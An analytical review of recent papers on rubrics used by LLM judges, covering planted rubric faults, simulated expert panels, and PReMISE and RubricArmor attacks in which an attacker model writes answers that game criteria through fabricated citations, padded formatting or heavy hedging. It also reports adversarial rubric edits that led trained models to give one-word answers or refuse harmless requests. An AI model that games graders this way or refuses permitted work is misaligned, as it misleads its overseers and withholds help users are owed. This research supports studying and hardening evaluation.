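Qi and colleagues used a language model to plant most of the faults. They gave it the task, the full rubric, a definition of one fault and a list of criteria to spoil, and told it to leave the other criteria unchanged. To make a criterion hackable, for example, the model had to replace the real requirement with one on the same topic that asked only for something such as a keyword, a section heading or a minimum length. A program deleted criteria and shifted weights, since those changes didn't need a model.

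The researchers planted each of the first eight faults in all 60 rubrics, altering about half of each rubric's criteria, which made 480 faulty versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made a milder and a more severe version of each fault, adding 240 for a total of 720. On average, the faults affected 27% of the criteria in the milder versions, 53% in the standard versions and 77% in the more severe versions. They tested the ninth fault separately, with 105 versions of 35 rubrics, because it changes the weights, not the wording.

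Because the researchers know which faults they planted, they avoid much of the difficulty of grading without an answer key. But the original rubrics may already have had faults, so "clean" here means only that nobody damaged the rubric on purpose. In the earlier work, experts found subjective language in 53% of human-written rubrics, misaligned or rigid criteria in 63%, and missing criteria in 47%. Those rubrics came from other datasets, and the ones from GDPval and Terminal-Bench may be better.

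### Which criteria are essential?

One of the main measures in the study is the content validity ratio. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, trace it to a 1975 paper by C. H. Lawshe, who wanted a way to decide which items belong in a test or questionnaire. A panel of experts rates each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The ratio is

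$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ is the number of members who call the item essential. If 4 of 5 members call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. It is 1 if all five do and −1 if none do. Qi and colleagues call a criterion "core" if its ratio is above 0, which takes three votes out of five.

Three votes out of five is weak evidence about any one criterion. If every panel member voted by coin toss, half of all criteria would count as core, and 19% would get a ratio of 0.6 or more. Ayre and Scally calculate that a panel of five must be unanimous for its agreement to clearly exceed chance. The average over a whole rubric is steadier, and most of the study's results use averages.

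A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 played every expert on the panel. For each task, a language model read the instructions and wrote one-line descriptions of five suitable experts. For the ambulance review, they were a medical director, a paramedic who checks the quality of cardiac care, a cardiologist, a protocol compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The instructions GPT-5.5 received for each role differed only in the line describing the expert.

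The chance calculation assumes that panel members judge independently. Five personas played by one model share that model's knowledge and errors, and telling it to be a cardiologist doesn't give it a cardiologist's experience. When all five call a criterion essential, the safest conclusion is that GPT-5.5 consistently rates it essential. The ratio may still be useful, but it measures one model's ratings of a rubric rather than content validity as Lawshe meant it.

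To check whether their results depended on GPT-5.5, Qi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore the original rubrics and three of the faults. The ratio fell by similar amounts with each model. The drop for those faults is therefore not specific to GPT-5.5, but it could still come from an error that many models share.

Some outside evidence suggests that simulated panels can stand in for real ones. Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, had three models play doctors, researchers and patients' relatives, and compared them with human panels. The two kinds of panel agreed on whether a questionnaire item was relevant for 89% to 100% of items. This overstates how well the models did, because every section of the questionnaires met the relevance threshold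 with both kinds of panel, so a panel that approved every item would also have agreed with the human panels on most items. The study also didn't test whether models can rank items by importance, which they would need to do to find badly chosen weights.

### What the faults did to the measures

Qi and colleagues calculated 17 quality signals for each rubric, including its average content validity ratio, the average relevance of its criteria and the number of criteria. They report changes as Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a value of 0.8 is large.

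Three faults sharply lowered the average content validity ratio, which fell by 2.83 for hackable criteria, 2.04 for rigid ones and 1.85 for misaligned ones. This makes sense, because few readers would call it essential that a reply contain one exact sentence or mention a keyword. A low ratio would help identify these faults even without the original for comparison, because a randomly chosen hackable version had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen original only 13% of the time. The figure was 15% for rigid versions and 18% for misaligned ones.

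Three other faults mainly changed the number of criteria. Duplicating criteria added 7.3 on average, deleting them removed 7.3, and merging them in pairs removed 3.9.

Subjective language and ungrounded verification were much harder to detect. Ungrounded verification is the most dangerous fault in the shop's case, yet no signal changed by more than 0.32 for ungrounded criteria, probably because the panel judged what a criterion was about and not whether anyone could check it. A panel would probably call "States the correct return window" essential because the return window is essential, even though a judge who doesn't know the policy could pass the 60-day reply under it.

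The planted damage was also heavy. As hackable criteria took up more of a rubric, the average ratio fell in proportion, with a slope of −1.55. Based on the counts above, each rubric probably had about 14 criteria. If the same slope holds for very small amounts of damage, spoiling one of the 14 would lower the average by about 0.11, which would be hard to notice without the original rubric. Yet one heavily weighted hackable criterion could be enough to give a bad answer a good grade.

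### Naming the fault

A classifier that used the signals named the planted fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that only read the rubric. Both did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight faults, but the comparison between them overstates the classifier's advantage.

The classifier used the change in each signal between the clean original and the faulty version, while the model saw a single rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong with it. Having the original is a large advantage. Someone who only counted the criteria in both versions could usually recognise three of the eight faults (duplicates, deletions and mergers) and, by guessing among the other five, would be right about half the time overall (3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 0.5). A developer checking a new rubric has no clean original to compare it with.

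The model recognised only 18% of the 60 rubrics without planted faults as sound, or about 11, and reported faults in the rest. It looks impractical as a screening tool, since a developer would have to look into complaints about most rubrics, though some of those complaints may have been justified. If GDPval and Terminal-Bench resemble the human-written rubrics in the earlier work, where each of three faults affected around half of the rubrics or more, far fewer than 60 of the originals were sound. To settle this, people would have to read the 49 or so disputed rubrics and decide which complaints were right.

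Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Before the planting experiment, Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro look for the original eight faults in 50 existing rubrics. Human annotators had marked only four of the rubrics as hackable, and neither model correctly flagged any of them. Yet two of the three models compared picked out nearly the same rubrics as hackable, with a kappa of 0.78. Four rubrics are too few for a firm conclusion, and the annotators could be wrong. But hackable criteria caused the largest change of any fault when a model planted them, so success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that people write by accident. The agreement between models is also a reason for caution about the panel, because only other models have checked its results.

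### Why merging criteria looks like an improvement

Merging criteria makes a rubric worse, but it raised the average relevance of the criteria, weighted by their points, by 1.50 standard deviations. The more criteria the researchers merged, the more the average rose.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a panel rates the relevance of four equally weighted criteria at the shoe shop from 0 to 1:

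| Criterion | Relevance |
|---|---|
| States the 30-day window | 1.0 |
| Explains how to start a return | 0.8 |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.4 |
| Thanks the customer | 0.2 |

The average is 0.6. Now the shop merges the first criterion with the third and the second with the fourth. A panel member will probably rate "states the 30-day window and has a friendly tone" as highly relevant, because half of it is. If each merged criterion gets the rating of its more important half, the two score 1.0 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.9. The weak criteria no longer lower the average, though all their requirements are still in the rubric.

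Under the old rubric, a correct but brusque reply lost only the points for tone. Under the new one, it fails the merged criterion and also loses the points for the return window, which is a false reject. A lenient judge might pass the reply because it meets the important half of the criterion, but then the rubric no longer checks tone, and another judge might fail the same reply.

Qi and colleagues point out that this affects any quality measure that averages relevance over criteria. If a developer used a model to rewrite rubrics to raise such a score, they could end up with a few long criteria that cover everything and can't be marked consistently. They could detect the problem by comparing the number of criteria with the earlier version, if they still had it, but a rubric written that way from the start would have no earlier version to compare.

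### Weights that run against importance

Failure score retention measures how cheaply an answer can omit something essential. It is the share of a full score that an answer keeps after failing one core criterion, taking whichever core criterion costs the least to fail:

$$\text{retention} = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{core}} \left(1 - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

The shop's positive criteria had weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that fails only the first keeps 5 of 10 points, or 0.5. Failing only the second leaves 0.7, and failing only the third leaves 0.8. If all three are core, the retention is the highest of these, 0.8, so an answer can miss something the panel considers essential and still keep four-fifths of the score. If the panel decides that the third criterion, a friendly tone, isn't core, the retention falls to 0.7.

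A high value can come from the length of the rubric rather than bad weights. With 14 equally weighted core criteria, a response that fails only one still scores 13/14, or 0.93. Fixing that would take a veto or a cap on the grade, because no choice of weights can give all 14 criteria a large share of the grade. The measure also depends on the simulated panel, which decides which criteria are core.

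Qi and colleagues also compared the weights in the original rubrics with the content validity ratios. The average correlation was only 0.195, though one would expect criteria that more panel members call essential to carry more points. In 10 of the 48 rubrics for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, it was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to get more weight. They couldn't calculate one for the other 12, possibly because a correlation is undefined when every weight or every ratio is the same.

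The experts who wrote the rubrics chose the weights, and GPT-5.5 labeled which requirements were essential. Where the weights and labels conflict, the labels could be wrong. The model had only the task's instructions to go on, while a professional may know that a dull-looking compliance check matters more than anything else in the report. The experts may also have given some requirements extra points for being difficult rather than important. The evidence therefore doesn't show that experts weight a fifth of their rubrics backwards.

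Chance could also explain much of the result. With around 14 criteria per rubric, a weak positive correlation will often come out negative. If the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, roughly 12 of 48 would fall below zero, slightly more than the 10 that did. The low average is more informative than the number of negative correlations. It suggests that the human weights and the model's judgments of importance are only weakly related, but not which is closer to the intended standard. Asking a few of the experts why they chose their weights would help more than adding another simulated panel.

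### From a faulty rubric to a wrong grade

The planting experiment examined only the rubrics, so it can't show how much any of these faults changes a grade. Hackable criteria should lead to false accepts and rigid ones to false rejects, but the researchers didn't count either. A fault's effect on the quality signals may be much larger or smaller than its effect on grades. For example, a sensible judge could still read "suitable information about returns" as requiring the right number of days. A hackable criterion does no damage until an answer exploits it, which is why methods for repairing rubrics often start from bad answers that pass.

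The earlier work offers some evidence that faults in a rubric are linked to its grades. Qi and colleagues studied model-written rubrics from two datasets that record which of two answers people preferred. Rubrics that disagreed with the human preference had 3.66 kinds of fault on average, compared with 3.15 for those that agreed. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the correlation is only 0.162, so the number of kinds of fault accounts for less than 3% of the variation in agreement. A weak link isn't surprising, because the count gives a clumsy duplicate the same weight as a fatal omission.

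They also tested whether grading results could reveal the faults. They measured how often different models using the same rubric preferred the same answer, and how much the scores varied across four answers from one model. For seven of the eight faults, these measures separated faulty rubrics from the rest little better than chance. The best result was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is to be expected for missing criteria, at least, because judges can agree perfectly while using a rubric that omits something important.

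## PReMISE: attacks on rubrics that are reused across many tasks

A hackable criterion does no damage until an answer exploits it, so an obvious follow-up to planting faults is to write answers that exploit the criteria people already use. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) at Amazon did this for rubrics that developers reuse across many unrelated prompts, such as the published constitutions that set out how an AI model should behave.

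Such a rubric can't include the shoe shop's 30-day window. It needs a more general criterion, such as "does not state false information", and the judge has to work out what is false in each conversation.

### An attacker, a judge and a checker

Three models take part in each attack. The attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, reads one criterion, a user's prompt and a good reference answer. It has to write an answer that scores at least 7 out of 10 on the criterion but violates the criterion's intent. Each attack starts from one of six strategies: impressive formatting, irrelevant detail, invented authorities, needless complexity, true statements mixed with subtle errors, or hedging so heavy that nothing in the answer can be wrong.

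The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores the answer on that criterion alone. If the score is 7 or more, the checker, Mistral-Large-3, reads the answer and labels it either exploiting or genuine. Roy and colleagues ran 500 attacks on each criterion and calculated what they call the Verified Fool Rate:

$$\text{VFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[J(p_i, x_i, c) \geq 7\right] \cdot V(p_i, x_i, c)$$

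Here $c$ is the criterion, $N$ is the number of attacks, $p_i$ is a prompt and $x_i$ is the attacker's answer to it. The bracket equals 1 if the judge's score $J$ is at least 7, and $V$ equals 1 if the checker labels the answer as exploiting. Suppose the judge gives 300 of the 500 answers a 7 or more, and the checker labels 232 of those as exploiting. The fool rate is then 232/500, or 46.4%. Failed attacks count in the denominator, so a low rate can mean either a sound criterion or a weak attacker.

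One of the criteria requires an answer to derive all its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. Roy and colleagues describe attacking it with an answer that is full of citations and technical vocabulary but whose claims have no real support. A judge that passes such an answer has made an error, though an understandable one if it can't look the citations up. Another criterion requires comparisons to be in a table with labelled rows and columns. A table of invented figures meets that criterion, so a judge that passes it has applied the criterion correctly. The fool rate counts both cases alike, so it doesn't show whether a developer needs a better judge or a better rubric.

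### Rubrics from six methods

Roy and colleagues attacked rubrics from six methods, applying each to four datasets of paired answers in which one answer is labeled as better. Their own method uses a model to name criteria on which paired answers differ, then repeatedly merges criteria that measure the same thing. On the UltraFeedback dataset, merging reduced 3,151 criteria to 711, from which they selected about 20.

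*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes Inverse CAI, a method for finding a few written principles from which a model can reconstruct the preferences in a dataset. A model proposes principles, a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group, and a test removes those that predict the preferences badly. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, which writes a criterion to explain the preference in a single pair of answers, revises it until a judge using it picks the preferred answer, and then selects a small, varied set of the resulting criteria.

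AutoRule extracts rules from a model's written reasoning about the preference pairs, and CritiQ looks for broad qualities such as coherence. AgentEval starts from a description of the task instead of preferences, and it produced the same four criteria for every dataset: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Criteria that apply to a prompt | Accuracy on preferences |
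|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | .582 | 33.0% | 82% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | .319 | 29.7% | 3% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26 | .513 | 50.2% | 40% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 6 | .358 | 43.9% | 75% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 3 | .558 | 51.7% | 63% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 20 | .531 | 46.4% | 58% | 65.0% |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judge models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The fifth column is the average share of a rubric's criteria that a model rated as relevant to a prompt from UltraFeedback. Accuracy is how often a judge using the rubric picked the answer that the dataset marks as better.

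AgentEval had the highest agreement, Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate, and other methods led on measures such as how many independent qualities a rubric covers. AgentEval did surprisingly well for a rubric of four generic words with short definitions. It had a much lower fool rate than PReMISE's twenty specific criteria, and higher agreement and accuracy.

Roy and colleagues argue that a specific criterion gives the attacker a precise target. Another, simpler explanation is that a narrow criterion passes many bad answers by design, on the assumption that other criteria will catch them. A judge applying a criterion about tables must ignore every flaw outside the table, even though almost any of those flaws could lower a score for "helpfulness".

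The experiment doesn't test that assumption, because each attack targets one criterion and the judge scores only that one. At the shoe shop, an attacker could fool the judge on the friendly-tone criterion every time and still earn only 2 points out of 10. So although the fool rate is 46.4%, PReMISE's full rubric could give high grades to far fewer than 46.4% of attack answers. The rate is better for comparing two versions of the same criterion than for comparing three broad criteria with twenty narrow ones.

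### High agreement with a high fool rate

Inverse CAI's rubrics had the second-highest agreement, .558, and the highest fool rate, 51.7%. The contrast was sharpest on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, where agreement reached .805 and the fool rate 68.7%. The method had reduced that dataset to three principles: prefer a confident and direct tone, prefer empathy, and avoid stray exclamation marks. A confident tone is easy for judges to agree on and for an attacker to give to a bad answer.

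High agreement doesn't make a rubric easier to fool, though. On the same dataset, AgentEval had an agreement of .811 and a fool rate of only 29.5%. The two measures seem mostly unrelated, so developers have to measure both.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the effect of deliberately raising agreement between judges. They had a model clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most and, for comparison, edit an equal number of other parts. On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed parts raised agreement between judges by .069, and by .074 relative to editing the other parts. The match with experts' ratings changed by −.007 (95% interval −.037 to .021), so any real improvement was probably small. The judges interpreted the disputed parts more consistently after the clarification, but apparently still differently from the experts. On a medical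 dataset and a dialogue dataset, neither agreement between judges nor the match with experts improved detectably.

The gap between models and people also depends on the rubric's criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. With a rubric about the quality of the answer, agreement between models and people reached 88% of the agreement among the people. With two rubrics that were more subjective, it reached only 58% and 66%. Principles about empathy and tone are similarly subjective, so agreement between judges is especially weak evidence for rubrics like those of Inverse CAI.

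### Auto-Rubric's low fool rate

Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate, 29.7%, but its criteria rarely apply. Of the twenty it produced from UltraFeedback, on average only 3% (0.6 of a criterion) were relevant to a prompt. One is about deleting every word longer than five letters, and another is about fitting a turkey into an oven that holds ten pounds.

If a user asks for a wedding speech, an attacker is unlikely to score 7 on the turkey criterion. The formula counts a lower score as a failed attack, which lowers the fool rate even if the criterion would be easy to fool on a question about turkeys.

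Even so, Auto-Rubric's fool rate of 32.8% on UltraFeedback is oddly high. If Roy and colleagues drew the 500 prompts at random, about 15 would be relevant to a typical criterion, and successful attacks on all 15 would add only 3 percentage points to the rate. Either the researchers matched prompts to criteria, or the judge often gave high scores on criteria that had nothing to do with the prompt. If the judge did this, most of the fool rate consists of judge errors on irrelevant criteria. A rate for relevant prompts alone would be much easier to interpret.

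Some of the narrowness may come from the version that Roy and colleagues tested. The criteria they list are mostly about single prompts, whereas Xie and colleagues finish by organising about 60 criteria under five broad dimensions. That organised version might apply to more prompts, and its fool rate could be higher or lower.

Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy in the table, but that isn't reassuring either, because judges predicted the preferences just as well without any rubric. The average was 68.7% in both cases, excluding one combination of judge and answer format in which the judge often refused to work without a rubric. Judges were instructed to consider each criterion only where relevant, and Auto-Rubric's criteria almost never are, so the judges probably relied on their own judgment with or without the rubric.

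None of the other methods clearly beat having no rubric either, and PReMISE's unrepaired rubric was about 3.6 points worse. Most of that loss came from UltraFeedback. Xie and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored the answers in that dataset, so accuracy there measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

Roy and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher than the rejected one. This removed criteria such as brevity that give the two answers different scores in many pairs but favour the worse answer about half the time. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, about the same as the judges' accuracy with no rubric. The fool rate fell only slightly, to 43.2%.

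### Repairing the wording of a criterion

A second kind of repair aims at the fool rate directly. For each criterion, Roy and colleagues collected answers that the judge had wrongly passed, answers it had wrongly failed, and answers on which judges disagreed. A model then rewrote the criterion using seven permitted operations:

- limit the prompts to which the criterion applies
- add a "do not reward" clause that names something worthless, such as headings with no content under them
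- cap the score if the answer has a serious flaw, such as a false claim
- split a criterion that covers several qualities
- replace abstract wording with something a judge can observe
- describe a known trick and state that it doesn't count
- stop strength on minor points from making up for failure on the main one

One criterion in the paper's appendix originally asks for complete, executable code and awards 1 to 5 points for completeness and correctness. A judge might apply it to a prompt that never asked for code, or reward a program padded with standard opening lines. The repaired version addresses both problems. It begins "Score 0 if the prompt does not request code or a code modification," and it tells the judge not to reward boilerplate imports or placeholder comments that add no functionality. But it doesn't give the judge any way to run the code, so a tidy program that fails when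 run could still score well. Caps have a similar weakness, since a cap for false claims works only if the judge can tell that a claim is false.

The researchers limited each repaired criterion to 150 words and two "do not reward" clauses, and they banned topic-specific examples. Without these limits, the model could keep adding a clause for every attack until the criterion was too long to apply consistently. They accepted a rewrite only if it lowered the fool rate on held-out answers. One of the procedure's two versions also required the rewrite to preserve agreement between judges on those answers.

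| Version of the rubric | Fool rate | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | .531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, agreement protected | 36.0% | .519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, agreement free to fall | 29.9% | .488 | 64.8% |

Out of 500 attacks on a typical criterion, about 232 worked before the repair, 180 after the cautious repair and 150 after the freer one. The attacks' success rate fell on all four datasets. Roy and colleagues call the cautious repair a strict improvement, which is a slight overstatement because agreement fell a little on every dataset. The loss was about .01 and would rarely matter in practice.

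A small loss of agreement isn't surprising when criteria get longer. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that examples and extra context tended to raise agreement between people and model judges, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The repairs add both context and complexity.

### Did the repairs make the judge better or only stricter?

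The fool rate uses a fixed threshold, so it falls whenever the judge becomes harsher. Suppose the new clauses take one point off every answer, good or bad. Attack answers that used to score 7 now score 6 and no longer count as fooling the judge. Good answers that used to score 7 also fall below the threshold, so the repair reduces false accepts but adds false rejects.

Accuracy on preferences wouldn't reveal this, because it depends on which of two answers the judge prefers, and a penalty that lowers both scores equally leaves the preference unchanged. Accuracy barely moved after the repairs, from 65.0% to 64.8%, which shows that they didn't disrupt these comparisons. That is a weak test, since judges do at least as well with no rubric. It would help to know what share of good answers scored 7 or more before and after the repair.

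*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each attack with an honest answer to the same question. Each question asks for a conclusion that the evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. An attack succeeds only if it is dishonest and still scores at least as high as the honest answer. Taking a point off every answer therefore doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks.

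Part of the improvement might also come from the rewording alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that safety judges react about as strongly to rewrites that keep a policy's meaning as to real changes in it. If a repair procedure tries several wordings and keeps the one with the lowest fool rate, it may keep a wording that happened to suit the test. A good control would be similar to Han and Kim's comparison, in which the same model edits other parts of the rubric, but here the model would paraphrase each criterion without adding restrictions.

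The repaired rubrics also had 18 criteria instead of 20, which could explain part of the fall if the two missing ones were easy to fool, but not all of it. Even if attacks on those two had always worked, removing them would only have lowered the average from 46.4% to 40.4% ((20 × 46.4% − 2 × 100%) / 18). The share of criteria relevant to an UltraFeedback prompt stayed at 58%, so the cautious repair didn't narrow the rubric in the way that makes Auto-Rubric's rate hard to interpret.

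The repairs very likely did close some loopholes, then, but the 10-point fall may overstate how much the grading improved.

### What the checker counts as an exploit

The results so far depend on the checker's labels. To test those labels, Roy and colleagues had three people label 42 answers that the judge had scored 7 or higher. Of these, 25 came from the attacker and 17 were ordinary answers from other models. The three people agreed well (alpha = .730), and their majority vote served as the correct label.

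| | People: exploiting | People: genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker: exploiting** | 16 | 6 |
| **Checker: genuine** | 3 | 17 |

The checker flagged 22 answers as exploits, and the majority agreed on 16 of them (72.7%). With so few answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 87%. The checker caught 16 of the 19 answers that people considered exploits.

The majority also judged 6 of the attacker's 25 answers to be good, although the attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was supposed to write bad answers that scored well. All 17 ordinary answers were judged good too, so the checker's six false alarms could have fallen on the attacker's good answers, the ordinary ones or some of each. Only mistakes on the attacker's answers affect the fool rate. Depending on where the false alarms fell, the checker flagged between 16 and 22 of the attacker's answers, while people found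 19. The fool rate could therefore be somewhat too low or somewhat too high, and correcting it would require knowing the checker's mistakes on the attacker's answers alone.

The paper describes the checker as blind to the judge's score. The printed prompt leaves out the exact score, but it does include the fact that an AI judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10, which is a pass, and it asks whether the answer earned that score or gamed the criterion. This might bias the checker towards agreeing with the judge, or towards finding gaming, especially since a list of nine warning signs follows. The checker made six false alarms and three misses, which suggests a bias towards finding gaming, though a difference that small could be chance. Running the checker again on the same answers without the sentence about the judge's score would show how much that sentence affects the results.

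The warning signs are a larger problem because they give the checker a fairly good description of what to look for, even though it isn't told which strategy produced an answer. The checker has to label an answer as exploiting if it shows any of these signs, which include fabricated citations, elaborate formatting with thin content, needless complexity and constant hedging. These correspond closely to four of the attacker's six strategies.

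The checker has no such help with another strategy, mixing true statements with subtle errors. Its prompt instead has it label an answer genuine if the answer sincerely attempts the task, "even if it has errors". Roy and colleagues open their paper with an answer much like the shoe shop's 60-day reply. Their checker could well label that answer genuine, since it looks like a sincere attempt with one mistake. The fool rate would then exclude the answer, even though it is a false accept.

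The warning signs can also inflate the rate. An answer with a clear table of invented statistics meets the criterion that comparisons appear in a table, and a separate criterion in the same rubric should catch the false figures. But the checker has to call the answer exploiting because the statistics are fabricated, so the attack counts against the table criterion. A repair might then add "do not reward tables with invented figures" to that criterion. It would then cover accuracy as well as layout, and an answer with one wrong figure would lose points twice.

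So the fool rate measures how often one attacker produces answers that score well and that one checker flags as gaming, which isn't quite the rate of false accepts. It is still useful for finding loopholes, particularly if someone reads the successful attacks, but the percentages are less reliable than the examples.

Roy and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might find exploits that Kimi-K2-Thinking missed. This holds only to the extent that the checker's labels are right, since false alarms push the rate up. The repairs may also be fitted to this attacker, because they drew partly on its successful attacks and were then tested against the same model using the same six strategies. *ImpossibleRubrics* also ties its results to its attacker, but it tries a second attacker that played no part in the main experiment. Doing the same for PReMISE looks affordable,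 since the whole PReMISE study used more than 3.2 million model calls and cost an estimated $4,200 to $5,500.

### Edits that pass a benchmark and fail elsewhere

Roy and colleagues tested each repaired rubric on new pairs from the dataset it came from. Developers usually want a rubric to work on other kinds of prompts too, and good results on one dataset don't guarantee that. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for and found rubric edits that preserved a judge's accuracy on a benchmark while lowering it on a different set of prompts.

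In the worst case, which concerned harmless answers, the judge's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. On the other prompts it fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, barely better than chance. In the three other settings, the losses were between 4.6 and 9.5 points. Most of the loss remained when the researchers gave the same edited rubrics to two other judge models.

Reading the edited rubrics didn't expose the problem, and in blind comparisons people and models tended to prefer them to the originals. This makes sense if each edit is a reasonable sentence that shifts the balance between two good qualities. In one example, the new wording favoured short answers. A judge using it preferred a bare-minimum answer to a helpful explanation, and a model trained on that judge's choices gave one-word answers. Training with an edited harmlessness rubric led a model to refuse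 harmless requests.

The 27.9-point figure comes from edits that were searched for because they did harm, so it doesn't estimate the effect of an honest repair. Ding and colleagues also tried edits that aimed only to raise the benchmark score. With the same judge, accuracy on the other prompts changed by −1.5, −0.9, +2.4 and −4.7 points in the four settings. A well-meant edit can therefore lower accuracy on other prompts by a few points without anyone noticing, or it can raise it.

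The usual precautions did little against the deliberate edits. A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, presumably because the same wording biased all three judges the same way. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark helped in three of the four settings but recovered nothing in the worst one. The second benchmark was also about safety, so even a test on the right subject can miss the prompts where the edit matters. The safest check for a repaired rubric is probably to have people label some of the prompts the developer will use it on, and to compare the old and new wording on those prompts.

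## RubricArmor and Rubricon: repairing a rubric with weak answers that pass it

A rubric written for a single task can be more specific than one reused across tasks, but each task then needs its own, so developers who want thousands of rubrics usually have a language model write them. Gaps in these rubrics matter most in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that even strong judges with a rubric can favour answers that judges without the rubric rate as worse.

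Two systems from October 2026 look for such gaps before anyone uses the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, which alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer procedure that uses deliberately weak answers in one of its several steps.

### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

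RubricArmor begins with a rubric that a model writes from the task alone. The criteria have equal weight, so an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

A successful round has six steps:

1. The attacker reads the task, the criteria and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fail the task, along with a short description of the defect.
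2. The judge grades the answer on each criterion separately. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. The checker reads the task, the answer and the description of the defect. It decides whether the defect is really there and whether it does substantial harm.
4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
5. The judge grades the same answer under the new rubric. The answer must now fail at least one criterion.
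6. A reviewer compares the old and new criteria, with the judge's verdicts on each. It approves the repair only if the new failure comes from a justified change and the rest of the rubric is still sound.

The attack and the repair therefore each have to pass two tests:

$$\text{attack succeeds if } s(y; R) = 1 \text{ and } q = 1$$

$$\text{repair succeeds if } s(y; R') < 1 \text{ and } b = 1$$

Here $s$ is the score of answer $y$, $R$ is the old rubric, and $R'$ is the new one. The value $q$ is 1 if the checker confirms a serious defect, and $b$ is 1 if the reviewer approves the new criteria. In the Paris example, the repaired rubric has an extra factual check. If the rubric now has two criteria in total, the answer's score falls from 1 to 0.5.

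Sometimes the rubric already has a criterion on the right subject, but its wording is too loose. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about convergence, where a wrong definition passes because the criterion doesn't define the term. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair. More than half of the tasks stopped early, and computing costs levelled off after about the third round, which suggests that many rubrics never changed. They may have been sound already, or the attacker may have missed their gaps. The search also excludes some false accepts, because an attack must earn full marks to succeed. For example, a dangerous answer that meets nine out of ten criteria scores 0.9 but doesn't count as a successful attack.

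### What RubricArmor's repairs achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. A rubric earned a point when the better answer scored higher and half a point for a tie. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the task | 70.11% |
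| Attacker describes defects but writes no answers | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes passing answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Chasing the Tail, the best rival | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Chasing the Tail refines criteria by comparing good answers with one another. RubricArmor beat it by about 3 points on average and had the highest accuracy on seven of the nine sets.

About three-quarters of RubricArmor's gain over direct writing came from the four sets on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In these sets, the better answer is usually the correct one, and RubricArmor requires each criterion to state any facts the judge needs. Much of the gain may therefore come from working out the right answer and writing it into the rubric. This improvement is less relevant to tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. On the two sets of chat answers, the gain was about 4 points.

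Some of the gain also seems to depend on the judge. On JudgeBench, which supplies four of the nine sets, the repairs raised accuracy by 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that had graded the attacks. When five other judges used the same rubrics, the gains were 6.7 to 8.1 points. The repairs probably fixed some wording that only GPT-4.1-mini misread. But every judge did better with the repaired rubrics, and on another benchmark, RM-Bench, the gains were about the same for all six.

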